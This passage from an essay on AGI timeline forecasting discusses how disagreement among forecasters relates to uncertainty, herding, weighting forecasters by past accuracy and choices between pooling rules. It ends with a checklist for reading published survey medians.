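People tend to disagree more and make larger errors when a subject is hard to predict. *Wisdom of crowds* found this pattern, with estimates varying more for harder forecasts. But forecasters who copy each other may agree closely and still be wrong. *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?* (Ferderer and Freedman, 2016) studied forecasters whose growth predictions appear in a monthly newsletter. Between 1977 and 2011, the variance of their forecasts fell by more than 70%, while their average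 forecast for 18 to 24 months ahead became less accurate.

Ferderer and Freedman suggest that forecasters had begun to share computer models and that economists' theories had converged. They also suggest that forecasters had less reason to stand out because a prize for the most accurate one had lost value and attention. They admit that part of this evidence is anecdotal. *Experts' earning forecasts* describes a similar pattern among financial analysts, whose predictions of company earnings were much closer to one another than to the actual results, and also attributes it to copying.

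People can also agree because their information is equally old. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a model in which forecasters with outdated information all fall back on the same long-run average, so their disagreement shrinks while their real uncertainty grows. Something similar may have happened in spring 2026. LEAP's three groups gave almost the same year-end forecast for METR's task lengths, and AI nearly reached it before the survey closed.

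Lahiri and Sheng's *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010) explains that disagreement between forecasters usually understates total uncertainty, which is that disagreement plus the uncertainty about future shocks that would affect all their forecasts. Disagreement is a better guide when conditions are stable and the forecast is for the near future, because shocks then add less uncertainty. Rich and Tracy, two Federal Reserve economists, found almost no useful relationship between disagreement and uncertainty in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, and concluded that disagreement "is not a reliable proxy for uncertainty".

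Forecasts of when AGI will arrive look many years ahead, and a war, a financial crisis or a technical breakthrough could make almost all of them wrong in the same direction. A wide split still shows that some forecasts are far off, because if one camp says 2030 and another says 2070, at least one must be wrong by 20 years or more. But a narrow range doesn't show that forecasts are accurate. The middle half of the dates given at the Summit on Existential Security spanned five years, which doesn't mean those forecasts are accurate to within five years.

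More data may not lead the camps to agree, either. In *Why do Forecasters Disagree?*, Patton and Timmermann (2010) found that economic forecasters disagreed most about the distant future and that their disagreements persisted. Differences in information couldn't explain this, so Patton and Timmermann concluded that the forecasters had different starting assumptions or models.

### Weighting people by their records

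One way to deal with a split is to give more weight to people who have been right before. If person *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, the combined forecast is the sum of *wᵢ* × *pᵢ*. The error identity still holds if every average in it uses these weights.

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), which analysed two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, describes growing evidence that people with accurate records tend to stay accurate. But a good record only weakly predicts the accuracy of any one forecast. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), forecasters' accuracy in the previous season had a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.14 with the accuracy of their individual forecasts in the current one, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Such a small advantage is valuable over hundreds of questions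 but helps little with a single question such as the date of AGI.

It also takes many results to tell skill from luck. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) found in simulations that the 64 matches of a World Cup were too few to identify the best forecasters. Few people have made 64 AI forecasts whose outcomes are known.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk provides one of the better records of forecasting accuracy. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions have known answers, and that these cover nuclear weapons, renewable energy and other subjects as well as AI. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate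 overall. This result gives no reason to favour one group over the other, even though they disagreed sharply about the long-term risks.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has analysed its own record on AI. Its combined forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, and did better on questions about quantities than on yes-or-no questions. Critics had called its performance on yes-or-no questions close to chance. Metaculus replied that its Brier score of 0.207 was clearly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, which is true, though the margin isn't large.

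None of these is a record of forecasting AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts can't have one, and that good calibration on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. Anyone who weights AGI forecasts by past results has to assume that calibration does carry over.

The combined forecast depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the early camp in the earlier example had given AI a 45% chance of success with the Millennium problems, and the late camp 3%. Weighting their AGI forecasts by this 15-to-1 ratio would raise the combined chance of AGI by 2040 from 45.5% to 84%. A single result in mathematics would nearly double the forecast for a much broader milestone. It makes sense to trust the early camp more after the recent misses, but not by the full factor of 15. LEAP should eventually provide a better basis for weights because it asks the same people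 many questions with checkable answers.

### One forecast or two

Some decisions need a single probability. Suppose preparing for AGI by 2040 would cost a government $20 billion, and being unprepared when it arrived would cost $100 billion. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then is above 20%. If one camp puts that chance at 90% and the other at 1%, their forecasts lead to opposite decisions. An official who has no idea which camp is right can average the two to get 45.5%, which is high enough to justify preparing. Averaging also prevents the official from choosing whichever forecast is more convenient.

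However, the pooling rule can change the decision. Tammet and colleagues prove that the mean and the geometric mean of odds are on the same side of 50% for any two forecasts, so the choice between them doesn't matter at a threshold of 50%, but it can at 20%. If the late camp said 0.1% instead of 1%, an official using the mean would still prepare, but one using the geometric mean of odds, which would be 9%, would not. An analyst who publishes only one of these figures therefore makes part of the decision for the official.

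A single figure also doesn't show how much the forecast could change. Suppose the early camp gives an 80% chance that AI will pass some test next year, and the late camp gives 10%. If you trust both camps equally and AI passes, your trust in the early camp should rise to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10), or 89%, and your forecast for AGI by 2040 should rise from 45.5% to 80%. If AI fails, your forecast should fall to 17%. In a group where everyone said 45.5% and expected to learn little from the test, the result would hardly change the forecast. An official who knew about the two camps might sensibly wait a year before spending the $20 billion, or pay for a better test.

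Separate forecasts are also more useful for planning. A country that expects AGI in 2030 needs emergency measures, while one that expects it in 2070 has time to train people and build institutions. A plan for the midpoint, 2050, might suit neither. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around", much as defence planners prepare for several possible crises without first agreeing how likely each is.

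An analyst can create camps that don't exist by drawing a line through a continuous range of answers. Dividing the HLMI forecasts at the median, for example, would produce an "early camp" and a "late camp" with very different averages, even though many of their members would nearly agree. It's better to report quartiles for data like those. If the answers have a real gap in the middle, the analyst should publish each camp's forecast and size, along with the mean for people who need a single probability.

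### Reading a published median

A reader who sees a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2047" can learn a lot more by checking a few details of the survey:

- How far apart were the answers? A histogram is more useful here than an interquartile range or a confidence interval.
- What exactly did the question ask? The definition of AGI matters, and so does whether respondents were forecasting a capability or its adoption. It also helps to know whether they named years or gave probabilities.
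- Who was invited, and who replied? A high response rate is reassuring only if the people on the invitation list represent the group in the headline.
- How did the analysts combine the answers? "Median" might mean the middle person's date or the year in which an average curve reaches 50%. Readers should also look for what happened to answers of "never", 0% and 100%.
- Do the subgroups agree? If they are far apart, as Asian and North American respondents were in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the combined figure depends on who replied.
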